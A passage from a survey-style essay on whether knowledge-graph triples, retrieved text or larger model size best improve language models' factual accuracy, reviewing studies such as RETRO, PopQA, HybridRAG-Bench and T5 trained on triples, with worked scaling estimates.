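Rare facts are the largest group that triples could add. Shen and colleagues found no match in any edition of Wikipedia for about a third of Wikidata's facts, though their program misses some matches. Models also make the most mistakes about obscure things. The first GPTKB run started from Vannevar Bush, and as it moved further from him, the share of entities that web searches could confirm fell to about 70%. GPT-4o-mini also began to invent fictional characters by changing a number in a name, such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". Triples could correct such errors, but the model would need to see each triple many times in training or have it in the prompt.

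Private facts, such as a hospital's records or a company's parts list, almost never appear in web text. The large gains on invented facts in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's clinical study show how much triples can help when a model has no other source for the facts.

A model also lacks recent facts until its next training run. In the first GPTKB, mentions of years drop sharply after 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data ends. Wikidata's editors can add a new prizewinner on the day the prize is announced, but journalists will also have written about the winner by then, so a current article in the prompt might work as well as a triple.

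The last group is facts that the text usually states in only one direction. An article about a famous person's little-known spouse will probably name the famous person, but an article about the famous person is less likely to name the spouse. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A, a weakness that researchers call the reversal curse. The first GPTKB had 318,000 triples that name someone's spouse, but the model also listed the marriage from the other side for only 8,000 of them. Of 61,000 triples that name a company's parent, only 6,000 had a matching triple that lists the subsidiary. Most marriages in version 1.5 were still listed from only one side.

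Some of the missing triples may be facts that the model had stored but left out, since it listed only a few dozen for a typical entity. Direct questions would be a better test. But a knowledge base can easily fill this gap, because a program can reverse every marriage triple in it without needing any text about the couples. Moiseev and colleagues did something similar when they trained T5 in both directions by hiding the subject in some triples and the object in others.

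## Does retrieving text help large models more than triples do?

Retrieved text usually raises large models' scores more than triples extracted from the same documents. Adding triples to the text can still raise scores by several more points, and carefully organised triples have beaten text on questions that ask for lists. Whether larger models gain less from text depends on how well they already know the facts and on how researchers measure the gain.

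A text retrieval system splits ordinary documents into passages, often about a hundred words long. When someone asks a question, the system finds the closest passages by comparing vectors, as KAPING does with triples, and adds them to the prompt. People call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Retrieving text doesn't require extracting facts or matching names to entries, and a passage keeps the context that a triple leaves out. But a passage may use a hundred tokens to state a fact that takes about 15 as a triple, and the extra text can make the model's answer worse. Text retrieval is even weaker on questions whose answer is a list. A knowledge base can return every film that won the Palme d'Or in one query, while a text search may have to find a different passage for each film.

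### RETRO and the tenfold saving

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a DeepMind model with retrieval built into the network and used throughout pretraining. Its results seemed to show that retrieved text could replace a great many parameters.

RETRO works through a text in chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it uses BERT to compute a vector for that chunk and searches a database for chunks with similar vectors. Each entry contains a chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document, so the model also receives the continuation of a similar text. A small extra network converts the retrieved entries into vectors, and some of the main network's layers use these to predict the next chunk. The model predicts the first chunk without retrieved text because there is no earlier chunk to search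 with.

RETRO's largest version had 7.5 billion parameters and drew on a database of 1.75 trillion tokens at test time. Borgeaud and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to GPT-3's with 25 times fewer parameters. Their detailed results instead compare it with Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion), because both beat GPT-3 on almost every part of the test collection, the Pile. RETRO did better than either on most parts. It didn't improve on its own text-only baseline for mathematics problems or technical chat logs, where the passages it found were probably no use.

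Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO's lead over text-only models stayed about the same from 132 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured the lead in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, which falls as its predictions improve. On one collection of web pages, RETRO predicted text about as well as a text-only model ten times larger. Larger RETRO models also made better use of extra retrieved chunks, as the smallest improved with up to 10 and the largest with up to 40.

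On Natural Questions, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters scored 30.4% without documents, and RETRO scored 45.5% with 20 Wikipedia passages per question. T5 gained less than one point on this benchmark from training on triples, compared with 15 points here. But T5 had to store its triples in its parameters, while RETRO could look facts up, so the comparison is better evidence for retrieval than for text over triples. Borgeaud and colleagues tested only their largest model on these questions, so we can't tell whether RETRO's gain depends on size.

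### How much of it was copying?

Web pages often contain the same text. If a test document quotes a paragraph that is also in the database, RETRO can find the paragraph and copy the next words, which improves its score without any better understanding of the subject.

Some of RETRO's results clearly benefited from copies of test text in its retrieval database. On a test made from Wikipedia articles, a model without retrieval had a perplexity of 23, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely tokens each time. Retrieval from Wikipedia, with the test articles removed, lowered this to 19, and retrieval from the full database lowered it to 3.9. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of that drop to copies of the articles that their filter had missed.

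RETRO's developers checked in two ways whether its gains came from copying. RETRO still beat the text-only models on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with anything retrieved, and on Wikipedia articles that people had written or heavily edited after the database was complete. The developers concluded that only a modest part of the gain came from leaked test text.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, objected that eight tokens are enough for a model to copy from. They rebuilt the 425-million-parameter version of RETRO and measured its error on each token. Retrieval reduced the total error by 11%, and by 42% on computer code, where repetition is common. Almost all of the reduction came from tokens that continued a match, even a short one, with a retrieved chunk. Retrieval made predictions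 slightly worse overall on tokens that appeared in none of the retrieved chunks.

Their model was small and their collection of text was about 2.5% the size of DeepMind's, so a larger RETRO may do more than copy. They also used the same network with retrieval switched off as their baseline, rather than a model trained without retrieval. Still, they make a good case against treating the factor of 10 as a general saving in model size.

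Copying is less of a problem for factual questions. If the passage states that Pulp Fiction won the Palme d'Or, the model should copy "Palme d'Or". But a small model that can copy facts won't necessarily match a large one at tasks where there is nothing to copy.

### Retrieval in larger and newer models

*InstructRetro* (2023) extended the method to 48 billion parameters. It continued the pretraining of an existing text-only model with retrieval, then trained the model to follow instructions. The resulting model clearly beat a counterpart pretrained without retrieval. But when researchers removed the added network for processing retrieved chunks, the remaining 43-billion-parameter model did about as well. The extra pretraining seems to have improved the main network itself, so the gain is poor evidence that a large model needs RETRO's added network when it answers. Similarly, ERNIE kept much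 of its lead over BERT when researchers replaced its entity vectors with random ones.

The most systematic test of model size uses smaller models. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model the five best passages for each question, from databases of different sizes.

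Their results point in opposite directions depending on the measure. On seven of nine benchmarks, smaller models gained more in the probability they gave to the right answer. The formula that Singh and colleagues fitted to these gains includes the factors

gain ∝ N^(−δ) × (D ÷ N)^(−ζ)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and δ and ζ are constants for each benchmark. The gain here is the reduction in the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, averaged over its characters. For Natural Questions, δ is about 0.6. A model ten times larger, with the same number of training tokens per parameter, would therefore get about a quarter of the gain.

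On multiple-choice tests, however, the larger models gained more in accuracy. Suppose a passage raises the right answer's probability from 0.1% to 1% in a small model, and from 30% to 60% in a large one. The small model's improvement is over three times as large on the logarithmic scale (2.3 against 0.7), but it probably still gives a wrong answer, while the large model may now give the right one. The accuracy result matters more to someone who wants correct answers.

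Singh and colleagues also built databases from text that the models had already trained on. For models with 728 million parameters or more, retrieving from this text still gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving new text. So the repetition of facts in web text is a weaker argument against putting triples in the prompt than against training on them. But these models were small and lightly trained by current standards, so they had probably memorised much less of their training text than a leading model would have.

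### Famous films and obscure ones

A stronger model should need less help with famous subjects than with obscure ones. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) tested this with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples using simple templates such as "Who was the director of X?" They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

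Without retrieval, GPT-3 answered about 35% of the questions correctly, and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, answered 25%. Nearly all the benefit of size was on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular ones, a model with 6 billion parameters scored about 15%, GPT-NeoX 16% and GPT-3 19%.

Mallen and colleagues then added a single paragraph from Wikipedia to each prompt. An open model with just 2.7 billion parameters now beat GPT-3 without retrieval, so it must have gained more than 10 points, assuming that it started below GPT-NeoX. GPT-3 gained about 7. Its answers changed as follows:

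| GPT-3 on PopQA | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without it | 17% | 49% |

Adding the retrieved paragraph changed 17% of all answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where it helped but only 14% of those where it hurt, so most of the harm came from bad searches, as it did with triples.

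Adding the retrieved paragraph fixed about 26% of GPT-3's wrong answers and broke about 29% of its right ones. By the same arithmetic used for triples, a model that could answer 47% of the questions by itself would gain nothing on average at those rates. This threshold depends on the search, which found a paragraph with the answer for only 42% of the questions. A better search would raise the threshold by fixing more answers and breaking fewer.

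Mallen and colleagues avoided some of the harm by searching only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each relation. Their best version reached 46.5%, 5.3 points better than any method that treated every question alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little from searching selectively, because their own knowledge was more reliable than a search for only a few subjects.

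Popularity isn't the only thing that separates new models from old ones. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, asked three of Alibaba's Qwen models questions about films and sport from early 2024, without retrieval:

| Model | Training data ends | Films | Sport | Sport, fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 72 billion | June 2023 | 24.4% | 16.2% | 3.8% |
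| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | October 2023 | 34.3% | 23.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Mid-2024 | 43.9% | 32.7% | 27.4% |

The newest model did best, although it has less than half as many parameters as the others. It may be better in other ways, but the sharp rise on fast-changing facts suggests that more recent training data accounts for much of the difference. An old benchmark can therefore make retrieval look less useful over time simply because newer models were trained on text about the events in its questions.

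### General models against clinical search tools

A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* seems to show that strong models have overtaken retrieval. Its preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that look up medical sources for doctors.

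Gemini answered 97.4% of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider on simulated health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%. The general models also did better on questions that doctors had asked in practice.

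The results are disputed. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer of the first version saw "fundamental flaws" in the design that undermined the conclusions. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that, after publication, UpToDate objected to the "limited, non-reproducible sample", and that the researchers had released their marking guide and some sample questions from doctors, but not the full set.

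Even if the scores are right, they don't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the clinical tools and the general models differ in their underlying language model, instructions and intended style of answer as well as their sources. A tool with a weaker model might have scored lower still without retrieval. Measuring the effect would require testing the same model with and without the medical library. The licensing questions also suit a model that has memorised textbook medicine, since people have been writing about that material for decades.

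### Text, triples and both

Lin and colleagues' HybridRAG-Bench compares retrieving text with retrieving triples within each model. To avoid questions the models could answer from memory, they started from recent research papers in artificial intelligence, technology policy and bioinformatics. A program extracted triples from the papers and joined them into a graph for each field. A language model then wrote questions using paths through the graph and the supporting passages. The benchmark has 2,869 questions, and human checkers judged 92% of a sample of the answers correct.

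The table shows accuracy averaged over the three fields. "No retrieval" is the best of three ways of prompting the model without documents. "Triples" means the triples directly attached to the entities in the question. The last column shows how much adding these triples to the text raised the score, calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | No retrieval | Triples | Text | Text and triples | Added by triples |
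|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 39.2 | 45.8 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 38.2 | 26.5 | 46.5 | 50.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 36.9 | 23.2 | 47.9 | 51.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 235 | 38.1 | 27.4 | 49.2 | 53.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 48.4 | 55.7 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 44.7 | 51.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | Not public | 32.6 | 23.6 | 45.9 | 46.7 | 0.7 |

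Text raised every model's average, while triples alone lowered it. The gain from text was smallest for the two largest models, at 8.0 points for Llama 4 and 4.3 for DeepSeek, and between 8 and 14 points for the others. But the extra gain from triples was largest for those two models, and it averaged about five points over all seven.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of question. These are the scores of Qwen2.5, again averaged over the three fields, with step-by-step prompting in the first column:

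| Kind of question | No retrieval | Triples | Text | Text and triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 28.3 | 37.5 | 52.3 | 62.0 |
| Several facts | 22.9 | 15.9 | 37.2 | 38.5 |
| Several facts, harder | 22.4 | 14.3 | 25.0 | 32.8 |
| What if a fact were different? | 87.4 | 3.3 | 37.5 | 29.4 |

Triples alone helped with questions about one fact, though less than text did. They failed on longer chains of facts, which is unsurprising because the program fetched only the first link. On the "what if" questions, Qwen2.5 did very well until it received triples, and then it often replied that it didn't know. Lin and colleagues suggest that a few nearby facts give a model too little to reason about a hypothetical case. These questions lower the averages for every kind of retrieval, so the first table understates how much text helps with factual questions.

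The five-point gain from adding triples is also an unreliable measure of their value, because the questions began as paths through the same graph, which favours triples, and the prompts with both sources were longer. A fair control would have replaced the triples with an equal amount of extra text. The triples were extracted from the papers, so they added no new facts, and they probably helped by supplying information from sentences that the text search had missed.

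More elaborate searches helped much more. EvoReasoner, which has the language model explore both the graph and the text in several steps, raised DeepSeek's average to 73.6% and the smallest Llama's to 56.4%. These averages are 29 and 17 points above plain text retrieval. The stronger model has an advantage here because the model also directs the search. LightRAG, which uses a graph only as an index for finding passages, reached 67.3% with DeepSeek and 55.8% with Llama, so a good part of a graph's benefit may come from finding the right text.

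Extracting triples from text also loses information. Lin and colleagues tested their extraction program on 106 documents, each with 15 facts that people had verified, and it captured 71% of the facts. The other three programs they tested captured 29% to 66%. A passage search can still find a sentence that an extraction program overlooked. When nothing is lost, text and triples can do equally well, as they did with the invented medical facts in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's experiment.

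### When triples beat text

Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GraphRAG*, found a case in which triples did better than text. They used medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles in which people had marked the entities and relations, so they could test a graph with hardly any extraction errors. GPT-4o answered the questions and was scored on the share of the correct entities it named.

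In the usual design, a program divides the graph into clusters of related entities, a language model writes a report on each cluster, and the search retrieves pieces of those reports. This design did slightly worse than ordinary text retrieval, scoring 11.7% on the medical questions and 18.3% on the Wikipedia questions.

The scores rose to 56.7% and 26.7%, well above text retrieval, when the researchers grouped each entity with only its immediate neighbours and listed the triples in a fixed format instead of having a language model summarise them. The summaries had left out facts and sometimes invented them. Producing them also took 46 minutes for the medical graph, while the fixed format took less than a second.

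But the best scores depend on the hand-marked triples. When a language model extracted the triples instead, the improved design scored 28.0% on the medical questions and 21.1% on the Wikipedia ones. A hospital with thousands of unmarked documents should expect scores closer to these.

The questions also favoured the graph, because Nishida and colleagues generated them from it and many ask for long lists, such as all the chemicals that cause any of the diseases a certain drug causes. Medical questions of this type have 40 correct answers on average. Ten short passages are unlikely to name them all, whereas a compact list of triples might. The scoring also did not penalise wrong entities, so a model lost nothing by copying a long list. On the medical questions, mixing text and graph reports in one search did no better on average than using the graph alone.

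### Training a model to build better graphs

If extraction errors limit how much triples help, one remedy is to train the model that extracts them. *AutoGraph-R1* (Tsang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to extract triples from documents. For some of the models, the reward depended on whether another model could work out the answer to a question from the triples, and for the rest, on whether the graph formed by the triples led a search program to the right passages.

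The paper highlights average gains of up to 4.4 points for the smaller graph builder and 3.0 for the larger one. These gains come from different ways of searching the graph, so comparing them doesn't show whether this gain also shrinks with size. Here are the gains in F1 for each method, averaged over five sets of questions.

| What the search returns | Method | Gain, 3-billion builder | Gain, 7-billion builder |
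|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | Similarity to the question | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Triples | Step-by-step exploration (ToG) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Triples | Neighbours of the entities in the question | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Passages | HippoRAG | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Passages | HippoRAG 2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The smaller builder gained more with four of the five methods. It had more room to improve because its triples contained more errors before training. On the documents for one set of questions, training for the first kind of reward raised the F1 score of the smaller builder's triples from 81 to 96 and the larger one's from 93 to 95.

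These gains measure the effect of improving the graph. They don't show how much a graph helps in the first place, because the model received material from one both before and after the training, and there was no comparison without a graph. The model that answered the questions had 7 billion parameters in every test, and only the builder changed size, so the results can't show whether larger models benefit less from triples when they answer.

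The same experiments allow a rough comparison of triples with text. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model built the graphs, the best method that returned triples averaged 38.3, and the best method that returned passages averaged 48.3. After training, the builder's graphs gave scores of 41.3 and 49.8. The passages contained more words than the ten triples or paths in the other prompts, which may explain part of the difference. The passage scores also depend on the graph, because HippoRAG chooses passages by following links between triples.

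## What does the evidence say about how capability scales?

On some factual tests, a model trained on triples can match a larger one. Rough estimates put the larger model at about 1.4 to almost 10 times the size of the smaller one, depending on the test. These estimates can't settle the older dispute over whether AI systems need explicit knowledge, because they concern the recall of facts and that dispute is mostly about reasoning.

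### The two sides

Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while. Then progress stalled, and simpler methods that could use more computation overtook those programs. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for searching and learning, which programs can then use to make their own discoveries.

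Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) applies a similar idea to language models. In its strong version, the hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, training ever larger networks will produce more sophisticated behaviour. The argument rests on what it takes to predict text. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5, and people manage about 0.7. To close the last part of the gap with people, a model has to make predictions that depend on understanding, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt. Branwen also gives reasons for doubt, including the possibility that a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason.

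It isn't obvious how either essay applies to triples. Moiseev and colleagues trained T5 on triples by the same general method used for web text, so they built nothing special into the network. ERNIE, with its entity vectors and fusion layers, is closer to what Sutton criticised. But web text is human knowledge too. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel raised the use of *The Bitter Lesson* to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that these models do use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and made the same case in a talk covered by NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). On this view, learning from experience will outperform learning from either web text or triples, and the bitter lesson gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

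The best-known attempt to write knowledge down is Cyc, a program that contains tens of millions of hand-written statements and rules. Building it took four decades and about 2,000 person-years of work. Its developers write down the everyday knowledge that readers rely on, in as general a form as they can. For example, if a story mentions a horse entering a barn while its head was wet, readers know that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that language models learn to be plausible rather than correct, and that a trustworthy system also needs explicit knowledge and an inference engine, a program that works out what follows from that knowledge.

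But Lenat and Marcus dismiss knowledge graphs, which are made of triples, as a "baby-talk" language that is fast to compute with but can't express enough. For example, every Swede has a king and a mother, but all Swedes share the same king and not the same mother. A triple can link one Swede to one mother, but it can't state either rule. Cyc looks up most plain facts on the internet or in databases, so its developers saw the least need to write by hand the sort of facts that fill Wikidata.

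Lenat and Marcus suggest using Cyc to generate millions or billions of true statements that people hardly ever write, such as that people believe cats can breathe, and training language models on them. This would avoid the main weakness of training on Wikidata, that the web already states many of the same facts. But they report no experiment, and a large model may by now have inferred most of these statements from text.

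The positions have since moved closer together in practice. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reject the claim that "scaling is all you need" and argue for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. They list knowledge graphs as one of seven research areas. Their examples of such combinations include Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which a language model works with the proof checker Lean, and chatbots that run computer code. They think combining the two is probably necessary for progress but not sufficient. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus argued at a 2026 event that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Claude Code, while still saying publicly that scaling alone will work.

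Part of this disagreement is about which approach gets credit for a result. If a language model writes a database query and reads the result, Marcus can count that as a success for symbolic methods. An advocate of scaling can answer that a general model learned to use the database, and that nobody had to build the knowledge into the model. Some of the evidence is also dated. Belle and Marcus call language models' mathematical reasoning brittle and cite a study from 2022, but by 2025 models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Patel pointed out to Sutton.

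### Three possible curves

The part of the dispute that concerns triples can be turned into a measurement. Suppose that a text-only model with N parameters makes errors at the rate

error = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in size then removes the same share of the errors. Now train models of the same sizes with triples as well, and find the equivalent size factor k, the number for which a text-only model with k × N parameters makes as many errors as the model with triples and N parameters.

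In this invented example, text-only models make a fifth fewer errors with each tenfold increase in size. The factor for triples starts at 2 in every case, and the factor for each error rate is in brackets.

| Parameters (billions) | Text only | Fixed saving | Steeper curve | Vanishing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 56.1% (2.0) | 56.1% (2.0) | 56.1% (2.0) |
| 10 | 48.0% | 44.9% (2.0) | 42.1% (3.9) | 46.5% (1.4) |
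| 100 | 38.4% | 35.9% (2.0) | 31.6% (7.6) | 37.9% (1.1) |
| 1,000 | 30.7% | 28.7% (2.0) | 23.7% (14.7) | 30.6% (1.0) |

If the saving is fixed, adding triples always helps as much as doubling the model's size. On a chart of error against model size with logarithmic scales, the lines with and without triples would be parallel. Triples would remove 6.5% of errors at every size, but the gain would still fall from 3.9 to 2.0 percentage points because larger models make fewer errors.

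In the steeper case, larger models gain more from the same triples, and the curves move apart. In the last case, the curves meet because the text-only model eventually learns from text what the triples provide. Branwen describes a stronger pattern in earlier language research, where the curves cross and the neural method overtakes its rival once there is enough data. For triples, a crossing would mean that adding them makes the model perform worse, as happened with some strong models when researchers put irrelevant triples in the prompt.

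Nobody has measured these curves for triples over a wide range of model sizes. The shrinking lead of Baidu's models on WebQA can't serve as one, because the models being compared came from different companies and were trained on different text.

### What the T5 gain is worth in size

The T5 experiment is the best available source for a real estimate. On FreebaseQA, the best text-only score rises from 34.0 at 800 million parameters to 45.0 at 11 billion. That is 11.0 points for a 13.75-fold increase in size, and since log₁₀(13.75) is 1.14, it comes to 9.7 points per tenfold increase. Triples added 2.2 points to the largest model, so

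k = 10^(2.2 ÷ 9.7) ≈ 1.7

The 11-billion-parameter model with triples did about as well as a text-only T5 with 19 billion parameters should. Here is the same calculation for four of the benchmarks, from the unrounded scores that Moiseev and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | Text only, 800 million | Text only, 11 billion | Points per tenfold increase | Gain at 11 billion | Equivalent size factor |
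|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 34.0 | 45.0 | 9.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| WikiHop | 21.5 | 24.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| TriviaQA, all questions | 30.8 | 42.2 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Natural Questions, all questions | 28.2 | 32.3 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Triples helped only slightly more on WikiHop than on FreebaseQA, but the factor is almost six times as large because the text-only models hardly improve on WikiHop as they grow. A large factor can therefore mean either that triples help a lot or that model size helps very little.

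The factors also change with the choice of test questions and baseline. On the second set of held-out questions for each benchmark, the factor for FreebaseQA falls to 1.4 and the one for WikiHop rises to 26, while those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions fall to about 1.0 or 1.1, practically no saving. Measuring FreebaseQA against the T5 with extra web text, instead of the best text-only model, raises its factor from 1.7 to 2.2.

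All of these numbers depend on the assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of model size, and that they continue to do so beyond 11 billion parameters, where there are no T5 scores to check against. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post based on experience of training models, cautions that bigger models don't improve results as automatically as people now assume. The calculation also ignores the compute used for the extra training on triples, which was shorter for the largest T5 than for the others.

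On FreebaseQA, the factors rise from 1.0 at 250 million parameters to 1.4 at 800 million and 1.7 at 11 billion. This looks like the steeper curve, but three sizes are too few to establish it. A straight line fitted to the three gains against the logarithm of size predicts a gain of about 4 points at 260 billion parameters. A parabola that passes exactly through all three gains peaks near 8 billion parameters and falls to zero at about 260 billion. There is no particular reason to believe in the parabola, but ruling it out would take results from a fourth size.

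### Savings from other improvements

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made similar estimates for many ways of improving a model after its main training. They use computation instead of size. If a model trained with computation C scores as well after the improvement as an unimproved model trained with C′, then

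compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

The compute-equivalent gain equals the equivalent size factor when models are trained on the same amount of text. If developers increase the training text in proportion to model size, computation grows with the square of size, so a size factor of 1.7 becomes a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.9.

Most of the improvements in the study were equivalent to increasing computation more than fivefold on some benchmark, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. The improvements most like a knowledge base of triples let a model look up information. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a search engine, a question-answering system and a calculator, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, a gain equivalent to more than 20 times the computation. It did not improve significantly on translation, although it had a translation tool. Adding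 RETRO's text retrieval to existing models was equivalent to 8 to 17 times the computation on one collection of web pages and 43 times on a set of Wikipedia articles, but made almost no difference on two other tests.

A figure of 1.7 or even 2.9 looks small next to these numbers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does well, and the 43 may partly reflect copies of the test articles in RETRO's database. But the comparison agrees with the earlier finding that looking facts up helps much more than training on them.

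Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has weaknesses. They ran no experiments and relied on published scores, often for only two model sizes. When they applied the straight-line assumption from the T5 calculation to a Google model trained on scientific papers, they got a compute-equivalent gain of 1,200,000 on one mathematics test (with majority voting), and concluded that the assumption must be wrong in that case.

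They also point out that the definition becomes ambiguous when an improvement's value changes with scale. In the invented example with the steeper curve, a text-only model would need 3.9 times as many parameters to match the 10-billion-parameter model with triples. But a model with triples would need about 3.5 billion parameters to match the 10-billion-parameter text-only model, a reduction by a factor of only 2.9. Both figures are correct, so anyone reporting the value of triples should specify which comparison they used.

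These estimates are now useful mainly for their method, because they compare improved models with outdated baselines, the plain GPT-3 and PaLM of 2020 to 2022. Developers now build several of the improvements into their products, including step-by-step reasoning and access to tools. Davidson and colleagues suspect that improvements for the same task have diminishing returns when combined. If so, triples should help less in a model that can already search the web than in a plain one. They also expect larger models to benefit more from many improvements, because step-by-step reasoning helped large models most and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use the tools. Some gains may therefore not shrink with scale, though this evidence may apply less to triples, because reading a triple takes less skill than using a tool.

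### A better knowledge base or a larger model?

One study from the same year recommends spending on the knowledge base. Papaluca, Krefl and colleagues (2023), in *Zero- and Few-Shots Knowledge Graph Triplet Extraction with Large Language Models*, asked models to turn sentences into triples. From "Abilene, Texas is in the United States", for instance, the model should extract (Abilene Texas, country, United States). They tried three kinds of prompt: one with the same two worked examples every time, one with about five related triples from a knowledge base, and one with five similar sentences and their correct triples. These are the F1 scores on WebNLG, a set of simple sentences, on a 100-point scale:

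| Model | Parameters (billions) | Two fixed examples | Related triples | Gain | Similar sentences with triples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 24.9 | 24.3 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 51.7 | 48.0 |
| Falcon | 7 | 6.6 | 38.1 | 31.5 | 56.7 | 50.1 |
| LLaMA | 13 | 12.9 | 37.4 | 24.5 | 60.9 | 48.0 |
| Falcon | 40 | 15.8 | 34.5 | 18.7 | 61.5 | 45.7 |
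| LLaMA | 65 | 21.9 | 37.7 | 15.8 | 67.7 | 45.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not public | 14.4 | 33.6 | 19.2 | 52.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4 | Not public | 15.6 | 39.4 | 23.8 | 51.0 | 35.4 |

The smallest GPT-2, when given related triples, beat a LLaMA model 500 times its size that was given none. Among the open models, the gain from triples alone falls by half between 7 and 65 billion parameters, while the gain from similar sentences stays about the same. GPT-4 doesn't fit this decline, but it may have lost points because of its wording. Papaluca and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that the OpenAI models often reworded the entities and relations instead of copying them, which the scoring counts as wrong.

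Their advice to invest in the knowledge base comes from comparing two trends. They shrank the knowledge base in steps and found that LLaMA's score depended on P, the percentage of correct triples that appeared in the retrieved material:

F1 ≈ 21 + 0.25 × P

With similar sentences in place of bare triples, the coefficient on P rises from 0.25 to 0.55. The score grows linearly with P but only logarithmically with model size. With related triples in the prompt, a tenfold increase in model size added about 3 points, while raising P by ten percentage points would add 2.5 points, as much as making the model six to seven times larger.

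This is a weaker argument for better knowledge bases than it sounds, because P measures how often the search succeeds, not the size or cost of the knowledge base. P can't go above 100, and each further percentage point probably takes more work than the last. As with WikiHop, the size factor is large because larger models barely improve at this task once they have the triples.

The set-up also made the knowledge base look more useful than it was. Papaluca and colleagues built it from the benchmark's own training and validation sentences, which overlap heavily with the test sentences, so the right triple was often already in the prompt. When only a few triples were retrieved, a program that picked among them at random was competitive with the language models. Papaluca and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

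Extraction is also a poor test of whether a model needs more facts, because the sentence already contains the fact. The model lacks the benchmark's conventions, such as which relations to list and what to call them. On a second benchmark, made from New York Times articles, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 1.7 with fixed examples and 64.7 with similar ones. The low score probably reflects unfamiliarity with the conventions rather than an inability to understand the articles.

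The advice may still hold for using a language model to fill a database with fixed relation names, because even an excellent model can't guess those names. But the evidence doesn't support a general preference for knowledge bases over larger models. The models are from 2023 or earlier, and the best of them scored far below a small specialised model trained on the task, which reached 94.7.

### Facts and reasoning

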